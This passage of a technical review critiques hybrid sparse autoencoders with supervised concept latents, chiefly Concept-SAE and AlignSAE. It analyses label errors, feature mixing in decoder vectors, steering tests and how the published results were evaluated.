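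Once the templates exist, the labels take almost no work to produce and contain no annotation errors, but the method only works for concepts that a team can deliberately write into text. Each question also has exactly one label, so the concept latents never train on text with two relations or none, which ordinary text would include.

The main risk is that a latent learns the wording of the templates. For example, both training templates for work city contain the word "work", so the latent could rely on that word with "where" or "city". Yang and colleagues trained on two templates per relation and tested on the other two. At layer 6, the correct concept latent was the strongest on all training questions and 91% of test questions, so what the latents learned mostly carried over to new wording.

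### Presence, representation and use

All of these labels describe the input. They don't show whether the network represents the concept at the layer under study or uses the concept to produce its output.

A concept can be present in the input without being readable from the activation. Yang and colleagues used the same questions and labels at every layer. The correct concept latent was the strongest 24% of the time at layer 0, compared with 17% for guessing, and 100% of the time at layer 6. Every question contained the relation, but at layer 0 the activation at the question's last token carried little information about it.

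The network may also fail to recognise a concept that a person would find in the text. Yang and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to paraphrase their questions. One paraphrase asked for the "calendar date that marks" a person's "arrival". "Birth date" is the correct label, but GPT-2 couldn't reliably answer questions phrased this indirectly. Training on them could make a latent fire on activations that don't represent the relation. Yang and colleagues excluded these questions from their main experiments.

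*Concept-SAE* treats each score as the probability that the network represents the concept internally. The training doesn't justify this interpretation, because the scores were trained to match another model's answers about the image. Suppose a network encodes gender but not beards, and 30% of the men in the data have beards but none of the women do. The predictions with the lowest squared error would be 0.3 for every man and 0 for every woman, so the "beard" score would track gender.

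Testing whether the network uses a concept requires changing the concept's activation and observing the output. *Concept-SAE* corrected a classifier's "female" label on some men's faces by raising the scores for "beard" and "adam's apple". This shows that the edit affects the classification, but raising a "beard" score that tracked gender would have the same effect. Checking whether the score separates bearded men from clean-shaven ones would help to show whether it tracks beards or gender.

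Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their one-to-one match between latents and relations comes from the supervision and may not reflect how GPT-2 organises the information. They also propose checking whether a latent is active to tell whether the model is using the corresponding relation. But like a linear probe, an active latent shows only that the relation can be read from the activation, not that the model uses it.

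### Wrong labels and co-occurring concepts

The effect of labelling errors depends on which images are mislabelled. Suppose a team wants a concept latent for skis and has 1,000 images: 400 with both skis and snow, 400 with neither, 100 with only skis and 100 with only snow, so snow appears in 80% of the images with skis. The ski labels are wrong on 100 images, or 10%. This example ignores the latent's role in reconstruction and treats it as a least-squares fit to these labels.

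First suppose that the activation represents skis and snow separately and that the errors are random. Images with skis then have the label "present" 90% of the time and images without skis have it 10% of the time, regardless of snow. The latent learns 0.1 + 0.8 × skis, where "skis" is 1 if the image has skis and 0 if it doesn't. The errors reduce the difference between its high and low values, but they don't make it respond to snow.

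Now suppose that the labeller relies partly on snow. It correctly labels all 800 images that contain both skis and snow or neither, but it misses the skis in 50 of the skis-only images and labels 50 of the snow-only images as containing skis. The average label is 1 when both are present, 0.5 when only one is, and 0 when neither is. The latent learns 0.5 × skis + 0.5 × snow, so it responds to snow as strongly as to skis, although the error rate is still 10%.

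The table adds the case where the activation represents snow but not skis. A latent counts as detecting skis when its value is above 0.5, and values of exactly 0.5 count as guesses.

| Label errors | Activation represents | What the latent learns | Agreement with labels | True accuracy | Accuracy when only one is present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Skis and snow | 0.1 + 0.8 × skis | 90% | 100% | 100% |
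| Follow snow | Skis and snow | 0.5 × skis + 0.5 × snow | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| Random | Snow only | 0.26 + 0.48 × snow | 74% | 80% | 0% |
| Follow snow | Snow only | 0.1 + 0.8 × snow | 90% | 80% | 0% |

Three of these latents agree with 90% of the labels, including one that detects only snow. Testing them on more images from the same labeller would not reveal the difference, and neither would rechecking the images labelled as having only skis or only snow. If the snow labels are correct, the biased labeller labels 100 images this way, all correctly, and its mistakes are among the 900 images labelled as having both or neither. The team needs to find images that it knows contain only one of the concepts, such as skis in a shop or an empty snowfield, and label them by hand.

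Even perfect labels protect only detection, because co-occurrence can still distort the decoder vector.

**The same labelling error rate does more harm when a concept is rare.** If 10 of 1,000 images contain a concept, and the labeller is wrong on 10% of the images that contain it and 10% of those that don't, it produces 9 correct positive labels and 99 false ones. Only about 8% of its positive labels are then right. For rare concepts, a small set of checked labels may be more useful than a large set of automatic ones. One published training method uses labels on under 0.1% of examples, so checking them by hand can be practical.

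### When similar models make the labels and score the result

Evaluation becomes circular when the model that scores a latent is likely to share the labeller's mistakes. If both associate skis with snow, a latent that fires on snow will look like a good ski detector. Kulkarni and colleagues use one CLIP model to provide the labels and a larger one to score the latents through CLIP-Dissect. In the main experiment, the larger model is also the network under study. They also tested a hybrid on DINOv2, an image encoder trained without text, and its average score rose from 0.194 to 0.291, but CLIP models still provided the labels and the scores.

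They repeated the scoring with seven CLIP-like models to check whether the result depended on the evaluator. Two of the seven were the labeller and the main evaluator, so only five were new.

| Evaluator | Earlier role | Ordinary SAE | Hybrid | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | Made the labels | 0.198 | 0.307 | 55% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14-336 | Main evaluator and network under study | 0.154 | 0.244 | 58% |
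| SigLIP | None | 0.189 | 0.289 | 53% |
| SigLIP 2, gopt | None | 0.188 | 0.290 | 54% |
| SigLIP 2, SO400M | None | 0.176 | 0.272 | 55% |
| DFN | None | 0.220 | 0.347 | 58% |
| PE-core | None | 0.207 | 0.312 | 51% |

The hybrid's improvement is no larger on the labeller's scores than on the other models' scores, so the labeller's quirks don't explain it. However, all seven models learned from images paired with captions, so they could share mistakes about things that often appear together.

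The check also provides little information about the concept latents, because the scores are averages over all latents and concept latents make up only about 7% of the hybrid. With the main evaluator, the retained SAE latents alone average 0.238, so most of the rise from 0.154 to 0.244 comes from removing low-scoring latents. Kulkarni and colleagues chose which latents to remove partly by their CLIP-Dissect scores, so this part of the comparison is circular too.

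Because CLIP-Dissect scores each latent against its best-fitting name, a latent trained on "skis" could also score well by detecting "snow". A more direct test would compare each concept latent with human labels for its assigned concept, on images chosen without using a CLIP-like model. With 200 images per concept, a measured accuracy of 90% would have a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

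## Training the concept latents first and the free latents on the remainder

Given labels, a direct way to build a hybrid is to train the concept latents first, freeze them, and then train the free latents to reconstruct what is left. *Concept-SAE* does this for image classifiers. Freezing prevents later training from changing what the concept latents respond to. But it also fixes their contribution to the reconstruction before any free latents exist, which can distort both sets of latents when named and unnamed properties tend to occur together.

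### The three training stages

*Concept-SAE* works on one layer of a frozen network at a time. The networks are ResNet-18 (a small convolutional network) and ViT-B/32 (a vision transformer that processes an image as a grid of patches). The datasets are ImageNet and CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs where the task is to classify each face as male or female.

Training starts with the concept tokenizer, the encoder for the named concepts. For each concept it projects the activation into a separate space and combines the result across channels or patches, using a set of weights W_merge. One linear layer turns the outcome into an existence score e between 0 and 1, and another turns it into a mask m that shows where the concept is. The tokenizer minimises

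‖e − e\*‖² + ‖m − m\*‖² + 0.1‖W_merge‖₁

where e\* and m\* are the machine-made yes/no labels and masks. The last term is an L1 penalty on the weights, not on the scores. It encourages each concept to draw on few channels or patches, but it doesn't limit how many concepts can be active at once.

The tokenizer is then frozen, and a concept aggregator learns to rebuild the activation from its output. The aggregator multiplies each mask by its score, passes the result through a small neural network, and combines all the concepts with a second set of weights, W_aggr. Its loss is

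‖ĥ_concept − h‖² + λ₂‖W_aggr‖₁ + λ₃ KL(W_merge, W_aggr)

The KL term measures how much the two sets of weights differ after both are converted to probabilities. It encourages each concept to write to the same channels or patches that the tokenizer read it from.

The two versions of *Concept-SAE* give these penalties different weights. The first weights the L1 term at 1 and the KL term at 0.01. The current version swaps the two terms in the formula but keeps the list of weights in the same order, so L1 gets 0.01 and KL gets 1. Anyone reimplementing the method should check the weights in the released code.

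In the last stage, a free tokenizer and free aggregator train together without labels, while the concept half stays fixed. They minimise

‖ĥ_free + ĥ_concept − h‖² + ‖z_free‖₁

where z_free is the free tokenizer's output. The stages last 30, 50 and 30 epochs.

The tokenizer never trains on a reconstruction loss, so training doesn't reward it for storing unrelated information in a concept's score to help rebuild the activation. The labels and the data can still introduce such information. Each concept also takes up more than one number in the code, because it has a mask as well as a score. The mask for "beard", for example, could reveal the angle of the head.

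### What the concept latents absorb

The concept aggregator has to reconstruct the activation by itself, although many properties of the image have no label. It minimizes squared error by predicting the average activation for each combination of scores and masks, and that average includes whatever usually occurs with the named concepts.

Suppose an activation contains only two properties:

h = c·u + s·v

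Here c is the strength of a named concept, "beard", and s is the strength of an unnamed one, "square jaw". Both have mean 0 and variance 1. The directions u and v are perpendicular unit vectors. In this invented dataset, c and s have a correlation of 0.6.

Suppose also that the tokenizer reads c perfectly. The least-squares decoder vector for c is the average of c·h divided by the average of c², which comes to

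u + 0.6v

The concept latent's decoder vector now includes part of the square jaw. Subtracting its contribution leaves the free latents with

h − c(u + 0.6v) = (s − 0.6c)v

The variance of s − 0.6c is 1 − 0.6² = 0.64, so 64% of the variance along v is left. The free latents can still find the direction v, but the value along it is now how much squarer the jaw is than you would predict from the beard, rather than how square it is.

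| Face | c | s | Concept half | Left for the free half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beard and square jaw | 1 | 1 | u + 0.6v | 0.4v |
| Beard, average jaw | 1 | 0 | u + 0.6v | −0.6v |
| Average beard score, square jaw | 0 | 1 | 0 | v |
| No beard, square jaw | −1 | 1 | −u − 0.6v | 1.6v |

The jaw is equally square in three of these faces, but the free half has to supply 0.4, 1 or 1.6 depending on the beard. Someone who looked only at the images with the highest values would mostly see square jaws without beards, and could reasonably name the latent "square jaw" without noticing the problem.

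**Steering with the concept latent changes both properties.** Raising c by 1 adds u + 0.6v, so the activation moves towards a squarer jaw as well as a beard. Suppose the rest of the network classifies faces by their jaws and ignores beards. An auditor who raises the beard latent will see the output change by 0.6 times the effect of the jaw, and may conclude that the network uses beards. To change only the beard, the auditor would also have to lower the jaw's value by 0.6, which requires finding the jaw's free latent and knowing the correlation.

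Removing the concept causes a similar error. For a face with a strong beard (c = 2) and an average jaw (s = 0), setting the concept latent to zero leaves −1.2v, so the activation now represents a jaw much less square than average.

A detection test would miss all of this, and better labels for beards wouldn't help, because the tokenizer already reads c without error.

Each unnamed property enters the decoder vector in proportion to its covariance with the concept, so many weak correlations can distort the vector as much as one strong one. Ten properties that are uncorrelated with each other, but each have a correlation of 0.2 with the concept, together add 0.4 to the vector's squared length, compared with 0.36 from the jaw.

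Labelling the correlated property removes its share of the error. If the team labels square jaws too and fits both concepts together, least squares returns u and v exactly. *Concept-SAE* trains the aggregator on all its named concepts at once, so correlations among them don't by themselves cause this problem. Correlations with unnamed properties still do, so a team has reason to label a few properties it has no interest in, if they often accompany a concept it wants to edit.

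### The same effect in unsupervised SAEs

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, found this kind of mixing in SAEs trained without labels. They trained an SAE with a single latent on activations built from two perpendicular features. When the features were independent, the latent learned only the more frequent one. When the second feature appeared only alongside the first, in 20% of the activations containing it, the latent also included the second at about a quarter of the strength of the first. The formula above would give 0.2 for a labelled latent, whose encoder cannot adjust. When the second feature was less common with the first than without it, the latent included a negative amount of the second.

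We have no list of a language model's true features to compare against, so Chanin and colleagues looked for mixing by adding latents. They took trained SAEs for Gemma-2-2b, added 64 latents to each, and continued training both the extended SAE and the original. If an old latent had absorbed part of a missing feature, its decoder vector should lose that part once the feature gets its own latent. They measured how much further the old decoder vectors moved along the directions of the new ones than along random directions. The movement was largest in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer and shrank with width, but was still present at 65,536.

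In one case they added a single latent, which came to fire on links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most in that direction fired on "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly for such links. Concept latents trained without free latents are in a similar position to the old latents before the extension, because there are few of them and most features that occur alongside their concepts have no latent yet.

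### Reversing the order or training both halves together

If the free latents train first and have enough capacity to represent both properties, they reconstruct c·u + s·v completely and leave no remainder. The free latents are then as good as an ordinary SAE. A concept latent trained afterwards can still detect beards, but its least-squares decoder vector is zero, so it is just a probe and cannot edit them.

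If the free half has only one latent and we ignore sparsity, reconstruction error is lowest when that latent represents the sum of the two properties, along u + v. The remainder is then ½(c − s)(u − v), and fitting the concept latent to it gives a decoder vector of 0.2u − 0.2v. Raising this latent would increase the beard and make the jaw less square by the same amount. Training the concept latents first at least gives them decoder vectors that point mostly in the right direction.

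Yang and colleagues also add the labels late, by post-training an SAE with a supervised loss, but their loss keeps a reconstruction term for the whole code.

Training both halves together doesn't automatically recover u and v, because

c(u + a·v) + (s − a·c)v = c·u + s·v

for every value of a. The reconstruction is perfect whether the concept latent's decoder vector includes none of the jaw or all of it. Training the concepts first selects a = 0.6, while joint training leaves the choice to the sparsity penalty and the starting point.

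To see what the penalty prefers, let both properties be either absent (0) or present (1), and let q be the share of bearded faces with square jaws. Suppose an L1 penalty applies only to the free latents, as in *Concept-SAE*. On bearded faces, the average penalty is proportional to

q(1 − a) + (1 − q)a

This is lowest at a = 0 when q is below one half, and at a = 1 when q is above it. Since a is the amount of "square jaw" in the concept latent's decoder vector, its correct value is 0.

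| Square jaws among bearded faces | Among other faces | Concepts first | Both halves together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 0.2 | 0 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.8 | 1 |

Joint training fixes the error in the first case and makes it slightly worse in the second. Chanin and colleagues found that an SAE whose two latents were trained together recovered two correlated features exactly. But in those tests the second feature accompanied the first at most 20% of the time, so the tests covered only the case that joint training fixes.

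One compromise is to train all the latents together, but give some weight to how well the concept latents reconstruct the activation on their own. Chanin and colleagues tested the equivalent in a Matryoshka SAE, with one general feature and three specific ones that appeared only alongside it. When the latent for the general feature trained only on its own reconstruction, it also learned part of each specific feature. When that reconstruction had no weight, absorption appeared instead, so the latent weakened or switched off when a specific feature was present. A weight of 0.25 nearly cancelled both errors.

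When the specific features had different frequencies, no single weight worked for all of them. The experiment also didn't use labels or a frozen encoder, so the best weight for a hybrid could be quite different. A team could start by unfreezing the aggregator during the last stage and checking whether its output for each concept changes.

### Whether the two halves are orthogonal

*Concept-SAE* says it splits the activation into two orthogonal components. Geometrically, this would mean everything the concept half adds is perpendicular to everything the free half adds, but none of the published losses requires that. In the example above, the two halves use the directions u + 0.6v and v, which have a cosine similarity of 0.51 instead of 0.

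The free tokenizer also receives the whole activation h, not the remainder h − ĥ_concept. It therefore has access to information about beards, and only the loss discourages it from using that information. If the concept half reconstructs beards poorly, the free half can lower the loss by adding what is missing.

Training in stages can provide a weaker kind of separation. After an ordinary least-squares fit, the remainder is uncorrelated with the concept, just as s − 0.6c is uncorrelated with c. The real aggregator only approximates this, because its penalties shift it from the least-squares solution.

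Free latents can also be uncorrelated with a concept and still carry information about it. In the earlier example, where an unnamed property appeared in 90% of the inputs containing a concept, the remainder was 0.9w₂ only when the property occurred without the concept, so a free latent with that value would reveal that the concept was absent. A nonlinear classifier trained to predict "beard" from the free latents would measure this kind of leakage, which a correlation could miss.

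Some methods do require all directions to be perpendicular to each other, including a variant in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) that fits one direction to each annotated property. This allows no more concepts than dimensions, so the paper uses an SAE for larger sets of concepts. A hybrid could still require its concept directions to be perpendicular to its free ones, but this would prevent the free half from correcting the 0.6v in the example.

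### Localization

*Concept-SAE* tests whether the concept half encodes only the named concepts by comparing its reconstruction errors on the face and the background of CelebA images. All the named concepts are facial, so the concept half should reconstruct the face better than the background. The localization ratio is the squared error on the background divided by the squared error on the face. The baseline is a concept embedding model, which represents each concept with two vectors and learns only from presence labels, without masks.

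| ResNet-18 layer | Concept-SAE | Concept embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.472 | 1.019 |
| 7 | 1.402 | 0.982 |
| 9 | 1.395 | 1.002 |

The background error is about 40% to 47% higher than the face error for *Concept-SAE*, while the two are about equal for the baseline. This is reasonable evidence that the masks and the penalties on the weights keep much of the background out of the concept half. The evidence covers only early layers, because deeper layers mix information from across the image.

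The ratio of background error to face error doesn't measure how well a method reconstructs faces. A method with errors of 0.50 on the face and 0.74 on the background would have a higher ratio than one with errors of 0.40 on both, but it would reconstruct both regions worse. The ratio could also exceed 1 for a model that always outputs the average activation, if backgrounds vary more than faces do. That model would be a useful extra baseline.

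More importantly, the test cannot detect when a concept is mixed with other features of the face. Masks may keep a necktie out of the "beard" concept, but a square jaw occupies nearly the same pixels as a beard. The ratio therefore misses the properties most likely to distort an edit to a face.

### Edits to misclassified faces

To correct the "female" label on men's faces, *Concept-SAE* raises the scores for "beard" and "adam's apple" to 1. For women labelled male, it lowers both scores to 0. The aggregator then builds a new activation from the edited scores to replace the original in the network. The edits were more effective in deeper layers of the vision transformer, but worked well in both shallow and deep layers of the ResNet.

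The first version concluded that ambiguous concept scores were "the cause of errors" and described the method as a step towards "an active, causal science". The current abstract more modestly describes evaluating, probing and diagnosing concepts. The edits don't establish the cause of the errors, because what the aggregator adds for "beard" may include part of a square jaw or of any other feature that distinguishes the men in CelebA.

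Replacing the activation with its reconstruction could also change some predictions, because a reconstruction loses information. The test therefore needs a control in which the aggregator rebuilds the activation from unedited scores. With only two classes, any disturbance that flips a wrong answer corrects it, so researchers should also apply the same edits to correctly classified faces and try equally large edits to an unrelated concept, such as freckles.

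The training masks are zero when a concept is absent, which complicates inserting one. An accurate tokenizer would predict a mask close to zero for a man with no visible beard, so multiplying that mask by a score of 1 should add very little. If the edit has a large effect on such a face, some of that effect must come from the tokenizer predicting a mask for a beard that isn't there. To insert a concept cleanly, a user would have to supply a mask as well as a score.

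### Adversarial images and finetuning

*Concept-SAE* also tests whether concept scores can be used to detect when a network is being fooled. The researchers altered images with the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the classifier's error. They then measured the entropy of the scores, which is high when scores are uncertain and low when they are close to 0 or 1.

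On ordinary images, wrong predictions came with higher entropy than correct ones, though the difference could be small. In the later ResNet layers on ImageNet, entropy on misclassified images was only 3% to 4% above the overall average. Adversarial images showed no consistent pattern. Their entropy rose by 0.015 at ResNet layer 14 but fell at layers 0 and 2 of the vision transformer. The first version explains the rises as confusion and the falls as false confidence. That makes entropy hard to use as a warning sign, because either change could indicate an attack.

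The current version adds a test of how well the scores separate adversarial images from ordinary ones. At ResNet layer 9 on ImageNet, the AUC was 0.869, well above chance, but average entropy rose only from 0.185 to 0.186. The scores evidently change under attack, but greater uncertainty is unlikely to be the main reason the detector works at that layer.

In the last test, the researchers finetuned one layer at a time on a mixture of ordinary and adversarial images. They predicted that finetuning would help most at layers where the attack had changed the concept scores most, measured by the Jensen–Shannon (JS) distance between the scores with and without the attack. The prediction mostly held. Across the four combinations of network and dataset, each with six or seven layers, the rank correlation between this distance and the gain in accuracy on adversarial images ranges from 0.79 to 0.94.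 The table shows some of the layers, including the worst fits.

| Dataset, network and layer | JS distance before | Accuracy gain (points) | Fall in distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, ResNet 5 | 0.066 | 15.7 | 0.031 |
| CelebA, ResNet 17 | 0.109 | 28.3 | 0.003 |
| CelebA, transformer 0 | 0.178 | 17.6 | 0.006 |
| CelebA, transformer 11 | 0.119 | 4.3 | 0.057 |
| ImageNet, ResNet 12 | 0.036 | 7.1 | 0.010 |
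| ImageNet, ResNet 14 | 0.038 | 5.4 | 0.011 |

ImageNet ResNet layer 14 had the third-largest distance of six layers but the second-smallest gain. On CelebA, the layers with the largest gains in both networks had the smallest falls in distance, and the transformer layer with the smallest gain had one of the two largest falls. This is a bigger problem for the explanation, because if attacks work by distorting the concepts, finetuning should restore accuracy by reducing the distortion.

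Depth might also explain the ResNet result on CelebA more simply. The distances increase steadily with depth, so ranking the layers by depth predicts the gains exactly as well as ranking them by concept scores. Later ResNet layers have more weights, so finetuning can adjust more parameters.

### The evidence for preserved discovery

*Concept-SAE* claims that adding supervised concepts does not reduce the capacity of the free latents. Its main evidence is four free latents that the researchers found by manual search, each shown with the eight CelebA images that activate it most. The appendix to the paper's first version shows more examples with 16 images each, including some from ImageNet.

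These examples show that some free latents respond to recognisable features, but not how many others do or whether an unsupervised SAE would have found more. A latent's top images can also look coherent when its value depends partly on a named concept, as the square-jaw example suggests. Answering these questions requires a matched control and a measure that covers all the free latents.

The free half is also unusually small, with 36 latents for each dataset. The published CelebA list contains 37 named concepts, and the ImageNet list contains more than 200. ResNet-18 layers have 64 to 512 channels, so the free half has fewer latents than the activation has channels, whereas SAEs normally have many more. Chanin and colleagues found the most mixing in narrow SAEs, which suggests that 36 latents would merge many correlated properties even without labels. A matched control of the same width might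 therefore do just as badly, and the comparison would reveal little about how labels affect an SAE large enough to be useful for discovery.

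## Supervising reserved latents inside one autoencoder

A hybrid can learn named and unnamed features in a single SAE. AlignSAE and G-SAE (guided SAE) do this by applying labels to a few of the latents, so both groups share an encoder and a decoder. The whole SAE keeps training after the labels are introduced, which lets the two groups adjust to each other. The reconstruction loss doesn't determine which group represents a concept, so other losses must be added to do that.

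Yang and colleagues trained AlignSAE on the 12-layer version of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. They first finetuned GPT-2 on biographies of their invented people and questions about them, so that it could answer from memory. They then froze it and trained SAEs on its layers, each with 6 concept latents and 10,000 free ones.

### The losses in AlignSAE

AlignSAE trains for 100 epochs without labels and then for 500 epochs with them. The second stage minimises a weighted sum of five losses:

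| Loss | Formula in the main text | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | ‖h − ĥ‖² | 1 |
| Sparsity | ‖z‖₁ | 0.001 |
| Binding | −log softmax(z_concept)ᵣ | 1 |
| Decorrelation | ‖corr(z_concept, z_free)‖² | 0.01 |
| Answer prediction | −log softmax(V(z_concept))ₐ | 0.5 |

Here r is the question's labelled relation, a is the correct answer and V is a small neural network. The decorrelation loss is the sum of the squared correlations between each concept latent and each free latent.

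The binding loss trains the correct concept latent to have the largest value of the six. The softmax turns the values into probabilities, and the correct latent gets 0.92 whether it is at 4 with the others at 0 or at 14 with the others at 10. The loss therefore doesn't require a latent to be inactive when its concept is absent.

The answer-prediction loss is meant to make the concept latents useful for answering the question. In the appendix, V receives only the value of the correct relation's latent and predicts the first token of the answer. The loss therefore favors different values of the "birth city" latent for Chicago and Boston, so its value would depend on the answer as well as on whether the question is about a birth city.

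Yang and colleagues say that each latent predicts the concept's value as well as its label. The final loss was about 3.4, which corresponds to a probability of only 3% for the correct token. A network that could only narrow the answer to 50 equally common cities, each with a different first token, would have a loss of 3.9, so the latents probably carry little information about individual answers.

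The appendix also defines some of the other losses differently from the main text:

- The sparsity loss covers only the free latents and averages over them. Relative to the reconstruction loss, this makes it about 13 times weaker. Leaving out the concept latents also removes the incentive for leakage that a penalty on the whole code creates.
- The first stage uses only the reconstruction loss, whereas the main text includes sparsity. Without a sparsity penalty, the first stage would train an ordinary autoencoder whose latents have no particular reason to be meaningful.
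- The decorrelation loss uses squared covariances instead of squared correlations. Covariance depends on the size of the latents. A free latent that copies a concept could shrink to a tenth of its size while its decoder vector grows tenfold. The reconstruction and the correlation would stay the same, but the penalty would fall by 99%.

Keeping every decoder vector at length one would close this last loophole, but neither description of AlignSAE includes that constraint. Even a penalty on actual correlations can leave leakage that depends on several latents together.

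### Training without labels first

Yang and colleagues found that using all the losses from the start could make binding unstable. They think strong supervision distorts the latents before they have formed a good dictionary, so training settles on a poor solution. To test this, they trained one version without the first stage.

Skipping the first stage barely changed binding accuracy, the share of questions on which the correct concept latent is the largest. Accuracy was 97.0% on both training and held-out questions without the first stage, compared with 100% and 95.4% with it. Skipping the stage affected the quality of the code more, raising the reconstruction error from 0.026 to 0.041 and the average value of the free latents from 0.021 to 0.268.

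The total loss was also 80% higher without the first stage, but the five losses in the training formula cannot explain the difference. The table shows each reported loss multiplied by its published weight.

| Contribution to the total | With first stage | Without first stage |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.026 | 0.041 |
| Binding | 0.076 | 0.061 |
| Answer prediction | 1.706 | 1.658 |
| Sparsity and decorrelation | 0.004 | 0.006 |
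| Sum of the five losses | 1.812 | 1.766 |
| Independence score × 0.01 | 0.048 | 1.578 |
| Reported total | 1.859 | 3.344 |

The independence score is the sum of the squared covariances between free latents. The appendix describes it as a check that is not used in training, but the reported totals match only if the score is included with a weight of 0.01. Without it, training from scratch gives a slightly lower total. If training did include this term, it would also have discouraged free latents from representing properties that tend to occur together.

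Larger free latents could explain the whole 33-fold increase in the independence score, which Yang and colleagues interpret as a sign that these latents became redundant. The score grows with the fourth power of the latents' size, so latents only 2.4 times larger would be enough, and their average value rose 13-fold. The experiment supports using a first stage without labels to get a better sparse code, but it doesn't show that binding fails without that stage. The version trained from scratch also had 100 fewer epochs, which may explain some of the difference in quality.

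### Swapping one relation for another

Binding accuracy on test questions rose from 0.238 at layer 0 to 1.00 at layer 6. To test whether the latents could also control GPT-2, Yang and colleagues asked about one relation and added the decoder vector of another relation's latent, multiplied by a strength α, to the activation. They counted a swap as successful only if GPT-2 gave the correct answer for the other relation and the same person. For example, on a question about someone's birth date, adding the "university" vector changed the answer from a date to "Wesleyan University".

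At layer 6, swaps succeeded 54% of the time at strength 1, 85% at strength 2 and 23% at strength 10. The best rate at layer 0 was 4%. The abstract gives a success rate of 94.8%, but no setting in the main results reached it.

Many failed swaps still produced an answer of the right type. For example, one swap from university to major at strength 10 produced "Geography" when the person's major was physical therapy. The counts below are for 1,000 swaps, consistent with the reported success rates.

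| Result | Strength 2 | Strength 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 846 | 234 |
| Wrong answer of the right type | 116 | 636 |
| Answer of the wrong type | 38 | 130 |

Across all swaps, the share with the right type fell from 96% at edit strength 2 to 87% at strength 10. Yang and colleagues conclude that stronger edits move GPT-2 to the right type more reliably, but they compare only the failed swaps, where that share rose from 75% to 83%.

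The tests provide little evidence that steering avoids side effects. A language model rated the fluency and coherence of GPT-2's free-form text from 1 to 5, and steering hardly changed either score. However, coherence on this task averaged 1.0 before steering, the lowest possible score, so it couldn't fall. The six-relation task also lacks a comparison with a supervised steering vector, so it doesn't show that these edits required a hybrid.

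### Which losses make the edits work

Yang and colleagues removed the three new losses one at a time and measured swap success at the best strength for each version.

| Version | Binding, training templates | Binding, new templates | Swap success | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All losses | 1.000 | 0.912 | 0.847 | 2 |
| No binding loss | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.053 | 0.1 |
| No decorrelation loss | 0.711 | 0.689 | 0.046 | 10 |
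| No answer-prediction loss | 0.177 | 0.172 | 0.720 | 100 |

The third row is the best evidence in the paper that leakage interferes with editing. After the first stage, the free latents can already reconstruct most of the activation, so the reconstruction loss does little to push information about the concept into a concept latent's decoder vector. The decorrelation loss penalizes the free latents for keeping that information, so the concept latent has to supply it. Without the decorrelation loss, the concept latents still detected relations well above chance but could hardly change the answer.

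The last row is harder to explain. The binding loss trains a linear classifier for the relation, and layer 6 clearly contains enough information for one, so the classifier should get above chance without an answer-prediction loss. The concept latents may have got stuck at zero, where a ReLU passes no gradient, but then it is unclear why swaps using their decoder vectors still succeeded 72% of the time. The paper reports no repeated runs, so a single failed run could be responsible.

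The strengths in the table aren't directly comparable either. A strength of 100 could mean a large edit or just a short decoder vector.

### Fragmentation and reconstruction

To measure fragmentation, Yang and colleagues calculate the effective number of latents per concept. They average each latent's value over all the questions about a concept, convert the averages into shares of the total, and take the exponential of their entropy. The result is 1 if one latent has the whole total and 6 if six latents have equal shares. AlignSAE scored about 1 from the middle layers onward, while an ordinary SAE scored in the hundreds or thousands.

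The formula covers only the concept latents, so it cannot detect leakage. A "birth city" latent that is the only non-zero one among the six would score 1 even if a hundred free latents carried the same information. With six concept latents, the score also cannot exceed 6, so the ordinary SAE's scores must come from a much larger set of latents, which makes the comparison unfair. A fair comparison would include all 10,006 latents in both SAEs.

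A second measure, the mutual information gap, takes the two latents most informative about a concept and divides the difference in their mutual information with it by the concept's entropy. AlignSAE averaged 0.173 and the ordinary SAE 0.000, which the abstract reports as an infinite improvement. But two equally good detectors would also produce a gap of zero, so the result doesn't mean that the ordinary SAE lacked a detector.

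Reconstruction error could show whether the labels damage the rest of the code. It was 0.0000653 at layer 0 and 0.0742 at layer 6, an increase Yang and colleagues attribute partly to enforcing interpretable latents. But activations can differ in size and complexity between layers, so an unsupervised SAE might show the same increase. Yang and colleagues trained unsupervised SAEs for other comparisons but don't report the reconstruction error of those SAEs at layer 6.

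The free latents also had little training data. AlignSAE was trained on one activation per question, and two templates for each of 6,000 facts provide at most 12,000 questions, barely more than the number of latents. Yang and colleagues don't identify what any of the free latents represent. AlignSAE therefore provides much more evidence about naming concepts than about discovering them.

### More relations and two-step questions

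With 91 relations from FB15K, a database of facts about real people, places and works, AlignSAE picked the correct concept latent for 98.7% of training questions and 75.7% of questions with new templates or people. Guessing would be correct about 1% of the time. The binding loss can therefore handle a longer list of relations, but the experiment did not include a swap test.

The two-step task, a harder test of control, uses 60 people and 20 relations, with questions such as "Who is the friend of the mentor of Avery?" GPT-2 has to name the mentor first and then the mentor's friend. Training assigns the "mentor" latent to the first step and the "friend" latent to the second. Binding accuracy was 100% at both steps.

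Swaps succeeded only 7.86% of the time at the best strength, about 50. Swaps with an ordinary SAE succeeded about 1.5% to 2.7% of the time, close to the 1.7% expected from choosing one of 60 names at random. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers chose the ordinary SAE's latents. If they used the positions that AlignSAE reserves for concepts, those latents would have had no connection to the relations.

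AlignSAE also steered better than a linear probe that classified the relation almost perfectly. To steer with the probe, the researchers subtracted its vector for the original relation and added its vector for the new one. Probe vectors also steered poorly on AxBench, so a difference between average activations would have been a stronger baseline.

Editing the concept latent seldom changed the answer, even though the latent always identified the relation correctly. Yang and colleagues attribute the low success rate to editing only one position in one layer, while GPT-2 uses information from all the earlier positions to find the second person.

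They also used the latents to follow GPT-2 as it learned the two-step task. Binding accuracy at the first step rose from 38% at epoch 10 to 100% at epoch 40, while accuracy on new questions improved only later. GPT-2 may have organised the relations internally before it could use them reliably. A linear probe trained at each checkpoint could probably have shown the same pattern, so this use doesn't require a hybrid.

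### Guided SAEs

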